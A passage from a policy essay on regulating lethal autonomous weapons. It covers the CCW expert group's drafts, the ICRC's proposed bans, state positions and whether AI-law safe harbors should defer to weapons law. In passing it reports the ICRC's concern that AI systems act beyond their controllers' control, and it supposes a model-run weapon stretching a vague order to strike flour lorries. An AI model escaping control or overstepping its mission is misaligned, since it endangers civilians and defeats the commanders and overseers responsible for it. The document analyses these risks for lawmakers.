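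The rule about anticipating effects is more demanding because it applies to each use. The same anti-radar munition might meet the rule over a stretch of desert that contains only an enemy air-defence unit and fail it over a city where the enemy puts radars on apartment blocks, so no manufacturer's certificate could establish that the weapon complies.

The rule does not specify how much an officer must be able to anticipate. Critics can say that an officer who does not know which radar the munition will hit knows too little to limit the effects. Defenders can reply that gunners do not know exactly where a shell will land either, and that knowing roughly how widely their shells scatter satisfies the law. The comparison is fair if the officer knows what is in the search area, because every place the munition might strike is then acceptable, but not if the officer knows only that the area contains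 radars. Because the rule depends on what IHL requires, disagreements about IHL, such as the one between Sari and the ICRC over verifying targets, are also disagreements about the rule.

The November 2024 draft would also have banned systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. By December 2025, the draft no longer included this ban and instead regulated how armies use such weapons. It described human judgement and control as "needed" for lawful use and listed measures that states "should" take.

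### Limits on the weapons that remain

The December text has a limit for each way in which an autonomous weapon can drift away from what its operators expected.

- **Targets:** States restrict the types of target that a weapon may attack.
- **Duration, area and number of engagements:** They also restrict how long it operates, how far it ranges and how many attacks it makes by itself.
- **Mission parameters:** The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, for example by learning while it operates.
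- **Deactivation:** People can switch it off in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- **Place:** It stays within a defined perimeter, and states use it only against "military objects".

The kill-switch in Aguirre's proposal might depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The measure on deactivation avoids this problem, because a loitering munition that destroys itself when its fuel runs low would satisfy the December text even if nobody could contact it.

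A smaller search area reduces the number of false matches a weapon finds. Suppose a drone's software averages one false match per 100 square kilometres searched. If an officer lets it search within 8 kilometres of a point, it covers about 200 square kilometres and finds two false matches on average. If the limit is 2 kilometres, it covers about 13 square kilometres, and about one flight in eight will find one or more.

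Mission length matters because an officer's knowledge goes out of date. If three civilian vehicles an hour enter the area after the last check, about half of ten-minute missions will encounter a new one, and a six-hour mission will encounter 18. Limits on the number of engagements help when many drones share a flaw. In the earlier example of 1,000 drones, half of which attack the wrong thing, an army that launched ten and then checked the results would make about five mistakes before it could stop.

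The December text contains no maximum hours, distances or numbers of attacks. That is understandable, since six hours may be safe over open sea while ten minutes may be too long in a town. But two armies could both claim to follow the rules while one allowed its drones a hundred times as much area as the other.

The adopted report seems to have kept most of these limits. Turkey's closing statement refers to a paragraph on mission parameters, and Human Rights Watch's account of the final text does not list the limits on duration, area or engagements among the deletions. Turkey understands that paragraph to allow a weapon to act by itself, including to navigate and protect itself, within parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

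### What human judgement and control requires

Most states in the talks want autonomous weapons to remain under "meaningful human control" at all times, according to Just Security. The United States and others object that the phrase means different things to different states. The summer 2026 draft instead required "human judgment and control" and specified that this did not imply constant direct control. The amount of judgment and control needed would depend on factors such as the setting and what the weapon can do.

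Under this approach, much of the human role comes before launch. An officer with a loitering munition has to know what the weapon can and cannot recognise, find out what is in the search area, decide whether the likely harm is acceptable, and set the limits. In the December text, the weapon also operates under a responsible chain of command, and a person assesses the legal obligations. After launch, the officer may only be able to switch the weapon off, and cannot do even that if the link fails.

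The December text also includes measures against the kind of mistake the Patriot crews made. States should train operators in a weapon's limitations, give them interfaces they can understand and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The Patriot's history suggests these measures are useful but hard to carry out. They also would not have covered the Tornado shootdown, because it was not an autonomous attack by most definitions.

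Negotiators argued even about where to put the word "human". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the expert group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked for it to apply to both "judgment" and "control". Turkey's closing statement refers to "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch used the same order when he presented the adopted report. If that is the final wording, a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control as long as a person exercises the judgment. It is hard to say whether any government will argue this, but the delegates probably had a reason to spend their last evenings on word order.

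### What the negotiators cut

In den Bosch circulated a draft report in July 2026 that incorporated his revised text of 5 June. He made further suggestions in August, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening day. Delegates then made substantial changes in the final week. The table compares the three versions on the points that changed.

| Point | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
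|---|---|---|---|
| How components belong to the weapon | "Functionally integrated" | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Loss of life | Not part of the main definition | Not part of the main definition | The weapon must be capable of causing it |
| Rule against making or transferring unlawful weapons | Present | Present | Absent |
| Law that human control should uphold | International law, especially IHL | International law, especially IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
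| Ethical considerations | Present | Present | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Restriction to military objects | Present | Absent | Absent |

The four technical requirements did not last long. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at a January consultation noted that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing from the December text. By July the draft required all three, plus explainability. On 3 September, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms under IHL, and he tried unsuccessfully to keep them by explaining what they meant in this context. Later that month, he told a preparatory meeting that people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances, according to an automatic transcript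 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

Understanding a weapon is a weaker condition than being able to rely on it. A commander who understands that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle one time in five meets a requirement to understand it, but a reliability requirement would be a reason not to field it. Traceability matters after an attack, when investigators need a record of why the weapon chose its target. The drones in Kokhanovskyy's account sent back no video, so a traceability requirement would have forced their makers to find another way to keep a record.

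Deleting the reference to law beyond IHL matters mainly outside war. Police are bound by human rights law, which the December text's reference to international law in general could have included. Human rights law still applies despite the deletion, and states affirmed in the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) that it covers autonomous weapons. But an interior ministry that bought a person-seeking drone would find little guidance in the expert group's text. In den Bosch's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader than IHL but still does not cover ordinary policing.

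The adopted report also omits the December text's requirement that states take the prohibitions into account when they design and develop weapons, not just when they use them. This requirement would have affected arms makers much earlier than battlefield rules do. Legal reviews, which the adopted report still mentions, may preserve some of the effect, because a state can discover during a review that a weapon is unlawful before it buys any.

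Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The group campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to emphasise the losses, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Both still regard the result as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The ICRC's two missing rules

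The ICRC supported the July draft as a starting point but proposed two additions. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

The wording of the ban on targeting people closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The addition about target profiles prevents a manufacturer from evading the ban by saying that its drone looks for rifles and not for people, since a rifle moving across a field nearly always has someone carrying it. The ban would not protect everyone an autonomous weapon might kill. The ICRC would allow a drone that recognises tanks, even though it kills their crews, because its target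 profile represents a vehicle.

Besides the risks to civilians, the ICRC is concerned about the rule against denying quarter, which forbids attackers from leaving no survivors or killing those who surrender. A soldier who wants to surrender to a person can drop a weapon and raise both hands. A drone would need to recognise that gesture and distinguish it from reaching up to throw something.

Supporters of person-seeking weapons could answer that some battlefields contain no civilians. An army facing repeated infantry attacks across a mined, empty strip of land might save many of its own soldiers by using person-seeking drones. This serious argument is why the adopted text does not rule the weapon out. The ICRC would reply that there will still be wounded soldiers on that strip, and that an army that owns the drones will also use them elsewhere.

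The restriction to military objectives by nature rests on a distinction in existing law. An object can be a lawful target because of what it is, like a warship, or because of its location, like a mountain pass. It can also become one through its use, like a school that soldiers occupy, or its intended purpose, like a civilian ship that a navy is about to take over. A sensor can recognise a warship by its shape, but it generally cannot tell from a school's shape who is inside, and the occupants may change within an hour.

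The December text already referred to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier form of its rule, but the drafters had removed the phrase by July. Such a rule would hamper militaries, because soldiers often travel in ordinary vans and put headquarters in ordinary houses, and autonomous weapons could not attack these. People could still attack them with piloted drones or other weapons after looking at the particular van or house. The rule would hamper militaries most where jamming makes that impossible.

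### Sorting the five example systems

The table shows what happens to the five systems under the adopted text, and what would change if states added the ICRC's rules.

| System | Does the definition cover it? | Under the adopted text | With the ICRC's two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun | Yes, if it could kill | Allowed with limits | Allowed against missiles and military aircraft |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Yes | Allowed where officers can anticipate and limit its effects | The same, for military radars only |
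| Terminal-guidance drone | No, if people chose the target | Ordinary IHL applies | Ordinary IHL applies |
| Person-seeking drone | Yes | Allowed where officers can anticipate and limit its effects, which excludes most populated areas | Banned |
| Weapon run by a general-purpose model | Yes | Not banned, but hard to use lawfully | Banned unless it attacks only objects that are military by nature |

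The ship-defence gun would be allowed with little difficulty under any version of the two-tier approach. Its crew can restrict it to fast incoming objects and switch on the automatic mode for only a few minutes at a time. They know roughly what its shells might hit over the open sea, but they may not in a busy harbour, so they would have to stay in manual control there. The ICRC lists missiles among its examples of military objectives by nature, so its rules would still allow automated defence against them, where automation is needed most.

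The anti-radar munition is also aimed at something military by nature, so the ICRC's restriction would change little. It would not protect the families in the apartment block, since the radar on their roof remains a military object. Only the rules about anticipating and limiting effects, together with the ordinary law on proportionality, would protect them. This is why the ICRC wants to add to the existing prohibitions rather than replace them.

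None of the new rules apply to the terminal-guidance drone when its operator has chosen the target, even if the target is a person. That seems reasonable, because somebody looked at the target and chose it. A drone with an optional search mode is harder to sort. It can select targets, which is enough to meet the main definition, but the exclusion for targets that people have determined would seem to apply whenever the operator leaves the search mode off. In den Bosch said that delegates should read the parts of paragraph 25 together, which suggests that the same drone could be covered in one use and not in another. It is less clear whether the drone is covered if its maker has disabled the search mode but could restore it with an update.

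The largest difference is over the person-seeking drone. Nothing in the adopted text bans it by name, and a government would need only one plausible lawful setting to argue that the weapon is not unlawful by nature. The rules would forbid officers to send it into a town full of civilians, but officers would have to judge each launch in the middle of a war. The ICRC's ban would not depend on that judgement.

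The drone attack on Zaporizhzhia shows how the ICRC's rule about military objectives by nature could simplify a dispute. If the drones' software was looking for propane tanks, Russia could claim that the petrol station fuelled the Ukrainian army and had become a military objective through its use. Investigators would then have to find out who bought fuel there. Under the ICRC's rule, it would not matter who bought the fuel, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature.

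The rules about anticipation and mission parameters are the hardest for the weapon run by a general-purpose model to meet. An officer who orders a model to stop supplies reaching a bridge has given it a goal but hardly any parameters. If the model decides that flour lorries count as supplies, it is debatable whether it has modified its mission or only interpreted it. Turkey's reading permits anything within parameters that a person has authorised, so it would allow a great deal under such a vague order.

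Testing may not settle what such a weapon would do either. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, warned delegates that simulations can indicate the behavior of only simpler, deterministic systems. It has an interest in this conclusion, but some people who build the models share the concern. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the view of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Because the adopted text no longer requires reliability, a critic of such a weapon would have to argue that officers cannot anticipate its effects. That is probably true for now in most places with civilians, but it might not remain true as models improve. The ICRC's rules, by contrast, would restrict the model's targets however good it became.

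Accuracy counts in a weapon's favour under the two-tier approach. Of the two person-seeking drones compared earlier, the one that often mistakes farmers for fighters would be lawful in fewer places, because its effects are harder to limit. Aguirre's criterion could instead impose looser requirements on that drone than on the more accurate one.

### Whether the prohibitions add to existing law

Most of the prohibitions repeat existing IHL, which already bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature, and bans attacks on civilians, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. The rule about anticipating and limiting effects expressly refers to what IHL requires. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL is nearly circular, since anyone who used one would already be breaking the law.

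Several governments wanted the text to reflect existing law. Turkey put on record that every "must" in the text reflects an existing obligation and applies to a state only to the extent that the state already has that obligation. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its acceptance of the text to suggest that the protocol's rules bind it as customary law. The United States, also not a party, wanted the text to state existing legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not one. The ICRC, by contrast, proposed its additions partly so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

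Repeating the law can still be useful. A lawyer reviewing a new drone could point to a rule that mentions autonomous weapons and requires people to anticipate their effects. Such a rule is harder to dismiss than a general principle that predates these weapons. But a loose restatement can weaken the original. The Swiss delegate wanted the text to preserve existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them".

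The same danger explains why the rule on manufacture and transfer was deleted. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from small quantities for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch told delegates that some of them rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations, which Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted. Of the prohibitions, this one was probably the most likely to add to existing law, because the general rules of IHL deal mainly with how armies use weapons and contain no comparable ban on stockpiling them.

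The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would more clearly add to existing law. Under that law, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is neither wounded nor surrendering, and no general rule forbids a machine from selecting that enemy soldier as a target.

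## Should a safe harbor defer to existing weapons law?

Legislators could reasonably leave it to weapons law to decide which attacks are lawful, as long as their AI law excludes weapons from its exemption for narrow systems. Otherwise, arms makers can claim an exemption meant for things like medical scanners and chess programs. Even this exclusion would leave gaps, because weapons law puts few duties on arms makers and the rules now under discussion for autonomous weapons apply only in war.

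### What weapons law requires now

A safe harbor that deferred to weapons law today would defer to the general rules of international humanitarian law, governments' reviews of their own weapons, and national policies. The expert group's set of elements would prohibit some uses of autonomous weapons and limit others, but it is not binding.

The general rules are the firmest part, because states agree that they cover autonomous weapons, but the ICRC writes that IHL "does not provide all the answers". The set of elements may add fewer than it first seemed to. When delegates met again a week after adopting it, they disagreed about what it contained, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The French and Spanish delegates thought the text kept the two-tier approach, while the Cuban delegate regretted that it did not. Brazil's delegate complained that it fails to recognise an existing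 prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC's delegate said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support but had dropped out of the final version. If Brazil and the ICRC are right, the adopted text lacks the rule that does most to keep a person-seeking drone out of a crowded town, and officers would have to derive it from IHL's general ban on indiscriminate attacks.

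Legal reviews take place before anyone fires the weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For the anti-radar munition, government lawyers would ask which signals it responds to, how often it mistakes one for another, and where commanders intend to use it. They might approve its use over the open sea but not over towns.

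Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls these reviews a legal obligation for "many states". The United States isn't one of them because it has not joined the protocol. Reviews also have a built-in weakness, because the government that wants the weapon also judges it. Article 36 provides for no outside body to check the result, and states do not have to publish it.

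Frequent software updates make reviews harder still. Engineers in Ukraine often retrain their drones' recognition models. If they released a version every two weeks and each review took ten days, reviewing all 26 versions would take 260 days a year, so the army would have to treat most updates as too small to review. But even a minor software change, such as adding one type of van to the list of targets, could seriously affect the people who drive those vans. At the September meeting, Ireland's delegate regretted that negotiators had removed a reference to reviewing weapons after modification. The French and American delegates listed the subject as unfinished.

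The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a US memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish reviews "generally within 10 days" of receiving the information they need, and the officials who approve these weapons should treat delays as an operational risk. Hegseth reissued the department's counter-drone guidance in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so some details may have changed. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law, and ten days may be plenty of time to review a radio jammer, but for a person-seeking drone it would leave the lawyers almost wholly dependent on the maker's own tests.

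The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the source of the definition Sari quotes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update. The directive's wording matters less to a legislator than its status as the defence department's own policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. An AI law that deferred to the directive would let the department that buys the weapons set the limits on them.

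### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's parties had a chance to start negotiating binding rules at their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, whom the parties had chosen to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). His total of 30 days matches the number of formal meeting days the expert group needed from 2024 to 2026 to agree on a nonbinding text.

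Both proposals had failed by the end of the week. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc, who relays accounts by NPR and Politico. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto. Early on Saturday they agreed that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under IHL and report back in 2028. The mandate allows the group to recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol but doesn't require it to.

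The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", which is probably a difference of translation. The choice of verb matters because states that negotiate are expected to end up with something to sign, whereas a group that elaborates could more easily end up with another report.

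According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), campaigner Max Tegmark complains that states are content just to talk about these weapons "for the 14th year". Both reactions make sense, since the CCW's parties have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, but no state has agreed to be bound by it.

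Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which published Aguirre's essay. The institute evidently thinks narrow weapons can do harm, and it seems to expect a separate treaty to deal with them. Aguirre's proposal therefore depends on talks like those in Geneva more than it might appear to.

### Who wants binding rules, and why

Most governments want negotiations. On 29 October 2026, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 163 states voted for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations", and nine abstained. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against.

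In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted an earlier resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The votes aren't strictly comparable, because the 2024 resolution arranged a UN meeting and the 2026 one asked for negotiations. Still, the United States and Israel have moved into open opposition.

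Russia's delegate argued in September that IHL fully covers weapons that use AI, that such weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how people control its own weapons. Autonomous defences save lives, as the Patriot's record against ballistic missiles shows. But if each state chooses its own form of control, Russia could decide that launching a drone towards a petrol station is enough control, even if the drone has no radio link. Russia also considers it counterproductive to discuss these weapons anywhere but the CCW, where it has a veto.

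The American delegation praised the September text but wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply. It suggested specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each state does in practice. The State Department made a similar argument to Breaking Defense (2023), saying that treaty negotiations between states with such different aims were "likely to fail" and that the group should first clarify existing law. That order is sensible if the clarification eventually ends. Five more years of this work would have lasted until 2031, and the guidelines would still have been optional.

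The US Army plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" (artillery and similar weapons) by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. "Autonomous" may refer only to launchers that drive themselves. If it also covers choosing targets, the Army could field these weapons before the expert group reports.

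China's delegate welcomed the September report, supported developing rules within the CCW, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. These positions leave open whether China would accept binding rules. With Russia and the United States objecting, China has had little need to take a side.

European governments disagree. Austria's delegate argued in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. France was ready to negotiate but would accept something else if others did not agree. In November it called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. Two anonymous EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey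 and Israel. They were describing other governments, but their account fits the British statement in September, which asked for a way forward with broad support and did not mention a binding instrument.

The ICRC wants a protocol that contains the two bans it proposed in 2021. Its delegate said states could settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations and should not use them as a reason for delay. In November the ICRC added that there was no time to lose because AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

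António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In August he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line", which they described as machines targeting people (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)). In the appeal, which the ICRC published, they also said it would become harder to establish who was responsible for errors.

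Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Someone who believes that no machine should choose whom to kill will object even if the error rate is low, so Russia's claim that the weapons can reduce harm does not address their objection. A law that judges the weapons by their compliance with IHL does not address it either, because IHL has no general rule that a person must choose each target. A legislator who shares Guterres's view has a reason not to defer even if the CCW succeeds.

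### Limits that AI companies set

AI companies can set their own limits through their terms of sale. A company can refuse a customer without anyone else's agreement, and its engineers may understand a model's weaknesses better than the army that wants it. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the Pentagon is using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the war against Iran, despite Amodei's doubts about fully autonomous weapons. That use is consistent with his doubts, since armies can use language models for many things besides attacking targets. A company might even sell to an army partly to have some say in how it uses the model.

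These limits could matter for the weapon run by a general-purpose model, because few companies make the most capable models. They hardly affect the other four example systems. An arms maker can train a small model to recognise tanks without help from a leading AI company, and the anti-radar munition needs no AI at all. Some developers publish general models for anyone to download, and they cannot refuse users after that.

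Company limits are also easy to reverse. A firm can drop a restriction to win a contract, or keep it and lose the contract to a rival that has none. These limits are useful while they last, but legislators can't treat them as a body of law that a safe harbor could defer to.

### Excluding weapons, or leaving them unmentioned

Legislators who want to defer to weapons law can exclude systems that select and attack targets from the safe harbor and leave their legality to weapons law. They can also defer by writing a general exemption for narrow systems without mentioning weapons. That exemption then covers most autonomous weapons because they are narrow.

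Suppose a company makes a person-seeking drone. If the safe-harbor law doesn't mention weapons, the company submits a safety case showing that the drone has a fixed and limited range of tasks. The agency agrees, and the company has an official finding that the drone qualifies for the safe harbor, which it can show to a foreign buyer, an insurer or a court. If the law excludes such weapons, the agency turns the application away.

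At first, little else would differ. Because the drone isn't general, its maker would avoid Aguirre's strict liability whether or not anyone certified the drone. Silence on weapons law would become a bigger problem if legislators later turned the safe harbors into lighter regulation, as Aguirre suggests they might, because the drone would then be regulated more lightly too.

AI lawmakers so far have preferred to exclude military AI from their laws entirely. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024 that also excludes national defence. These exclusions remove every duty in the law, whereas excluding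 military AI from a safe harbor would remove only a benefit.

| Situation | Silence | Exclusion from the safe harbor | Exclusion of military AI from the whole law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company asks for the narrow-AI exemption for a person-seeking drone | Gets it | Does not get it | Has no need to ask if it sells only to armies |
| Legislators turn the exemption into lighter regulation | The drone gets lighter regulation | The drone does not | AI law still does not regulate the drone |
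| A company adapts consumer tracking software to choose targets | Keeps the exemption | Loses it | Leaves the reach of AI law once the use is purely military |
| A police force buys the drone | Exemption applies | Exemption does not apply | AI law applies, unless legislators exclude police too |

Excluding weapons from the safe harbor looks like the best option in the table, but they would still be subject to the rest of the AI law. Some of Aguirre's rules, such as the limit on the risk of major harm, make no sense for weapons, so legislators would have to state which duties still apply. They could keep the duties to register a system, test it and preserve records, and drop the ones that assume a peaceful product.

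The drafters of a safe harbor would have to decide who loses the exemption. A company that sells tracking software to film-makers cannot know who will later put it in a weapon, so it would be fairer to take the exemption away from whoever adapts the software to select and attack targets. An exclusion for anything with a military use would also cover software that helps a pilot find artillery, even though the pilot still decides whether to attack.

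### Reasons to leave weapons to weapons law

The most practical reason to defer is to keep a bitter argument out of the AI law. An international agreement to stop dangerous AI development, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would achieve little without the United States and China. The United States has just voted against negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. If the agreement also restricted those weapons, governments that want to use drones freely would have another reason to reject the limits on general AI, which Aguirre considers more urgent. Legislators who think loss of control is the greatest danger might sensibly leave weapons out to secure those limits.

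Weapons lawyers also have expertise that AI regulators lack. Even the expert group, which included lawyers, soldiers and engineers, needed years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. An AI agency would have to repeat much of that work and could get the answer badly wrong, as it would by applying Aguirre's criteria literally.

Weapons lawyers' expertise is a better reason to consult them than to leave everything to them. An agency could use the group's definition without accepting its view of what should be legal.

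At the September meeting, several delegates argued for keeping the military powers in the talks. India's delegate valued the CCW because it brings those powers together with other states. Singapore's delegate said a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons did not join. He accepted that many people see a binding instrument as the "gold standard" but thought a premature one would not deserve the name.

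This argument is strong for treaties, because a treaty on Russian drones is worth little without Russia. It is much weaker for a national AI law. Ireland could refuse the safe harbor to Irish drone makers whether or not Russia or any other country agreed. Irish companies might lose sales to foreign rivals, which is a real cost, but one that usually comes with regulating a product other countries also sell.

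A single set of rules would also be simpler. With two sets, an AI regulator could approve a drone that a military lawyer rejects, or the reverse. India's delegate wanted to avoid parallel sets of rules for this reason. Austria's delegate also worried about a patchwork of rules, but concluded that states should quickly agree on binding ones. If they don't, each government will interpret the general law for itself, and deferring to weapons law will produce the patchwork anyway.

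### What deference leaves uncovered

A legislature that deferred to the CCW would give other governments influence over its own law. If Ireland's safe harbor covered any weapon that CCW rules did not forbid, Russia could, by objecting to new rules in Geneva, help decide which drones an Irish company could sell under the exemption. The general rules of IHL would still apply, but the specific limits that most states want would not.

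The CCW has a way to start talks despite a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol and the UN secretary-general must then ask the other parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to all states.

In August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, one more than the minimum. In September, Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

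However, states that are ready to negotiate may not be ready to defy the United States and Russia. In the last hours of the November conference, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but stresses that the CCW's strength lies in bringing all states together. A majority can open the conference, but a protocol would still bind only the states that joined it.

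Waiting for the CCW also means waiting until at least 2028. Even if the expert group recommends a binding protocol that year, the parties would still have to adopt it and governments would have to ratify it. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003. Governments are buying weapons faster than that. The Pentagon wants a path to its Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines. The command is still a proposal, and its four-star commander would need Senate approval. But every year of purchases gives governments and manufacturers more to lose from a ban.

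Deference would leave the person-seeking drone with almost no specific rules outside armed conflict. IHL applies only in armed conflict, and the mandate for 2028 concerns an instrument under IHL. Human rights law restricts police everywhere, but it contains no rule about drones that autonomously select people. Legislators could narrow this gap by excluding only weapons for armed conflict from their AI law, as the EU does by excluding military AI. A drone company that sold to police would then have to meet the AI law's conditions. The separation would be imperfect, because the company could sell the same model to an army and a police force.

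Criminals and armed groups are a different problem. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build autonomous weapons. Murder is already illegal everywhere, and gangs that commit it will not apply for a safe harbor.

The remaining gap is that if an AI law defers to weapons law, neither would closely regulate the companies that make these weapons. IHL mostly governs the people who use force, Article 36 reviews are a duty of governments, and the expert group deleted its rule on manufacture and transfer. Aguirre's liability rules are aimed at developers, but they would not apply under such a law. Manufacturers could in principle still be liable for negligence, but a family whose home was hit by a drone in a foreign war would probably find it very hard to sue the company that made it.

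Sudan shows why regulating weapons makers may do more than adding another rule for fighters. Drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 cases of civilians killed or injured there in the first half of 2026, and some of the drones were semi-autonomous, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. IHL already forbids deliberate and indiscriminate attacks on civilians, and fighters who ignore it would ignore an AI law too. A company that sells drones or recognition software from a country with working courts has more to fear from the law. Few of these drones were probably autonomous, so the figures don't show how accurate autonomous weapons are, but they do suggest that a law aimed at suppliers could accomplish something that IHL does not.

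### Deferring until a fixed date

Legislators could defer to weapons law for a limited time. They would exclude weapons from the safe harbor, leave the question of lawful use to weapons law, and set a date from which their own conditions apply unless states have agreed on binding rules. The end of 2028 would be a natural date, since the expert group reports that year.

A deadline would make delay less useful, because objecting in Geneva would no longer preserve the status quo everywhere. The effect might be small. Russia has little reason to care about Irish liability law, and the United States would care only if countries that supply parts for its weapons also set deadlines. Legislatures also postpone their own deadlines, especially when their armies and arms companies ask them to.

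The approach has one clear benefit even if it puts no pressure on anyone. Legislators would have to write the conditions before the deadline, while there is time to test them against actual weapons, and arms makers would know several years in advance which conditions they might have to meet.

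## Should a safe harbor adopt the two-tier rule as its own condition?

A safe harbor could adopt most of the two-tier rule. A manufacturer can build limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks into a weapon, and a regulator can test them. The requirement that people be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects is harder to adopt, because those effects depend on who uses the weapon and where, and the maker often knows neither. Legislators would also need a different standard for police and private guards, since the CCW text relies on the law of armed conflict.

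### A model clause

The following clause is only an illustration:

> A narrow system that can select people or objects and use force against them without a person's approval keeps the exemption only if:
>
> - the people responsible for using it can anticipate and limit its effects in the conditions for which its developer releases it;
> - before each operation, a person sets limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the total number of attacks, and the system cannot exceed them;
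> - the system cannot change its mission or these limits by itself; and
> - a person can deactivate it in time to prevent an unintended attack, or it shuts down or destroys itself when it reaches a limit.

The conditions come from the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS. That draft mostly listed what states "should" do, whereas a developer who fails one of these conditions would lose the exemption. The clause also covers any use of force, while the CCW talks are about lethal weapons, so it would apply to a drone that gives electric shocks. It would not apply to a self-driving car, which may hit a pedestrian but does not select pedestrians as targets.

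The limit on attacks has to apply to the whole operation. If it applied to each machine, an army could launch 1,000 single-use drones at once and each would comply with a one-attack limit.

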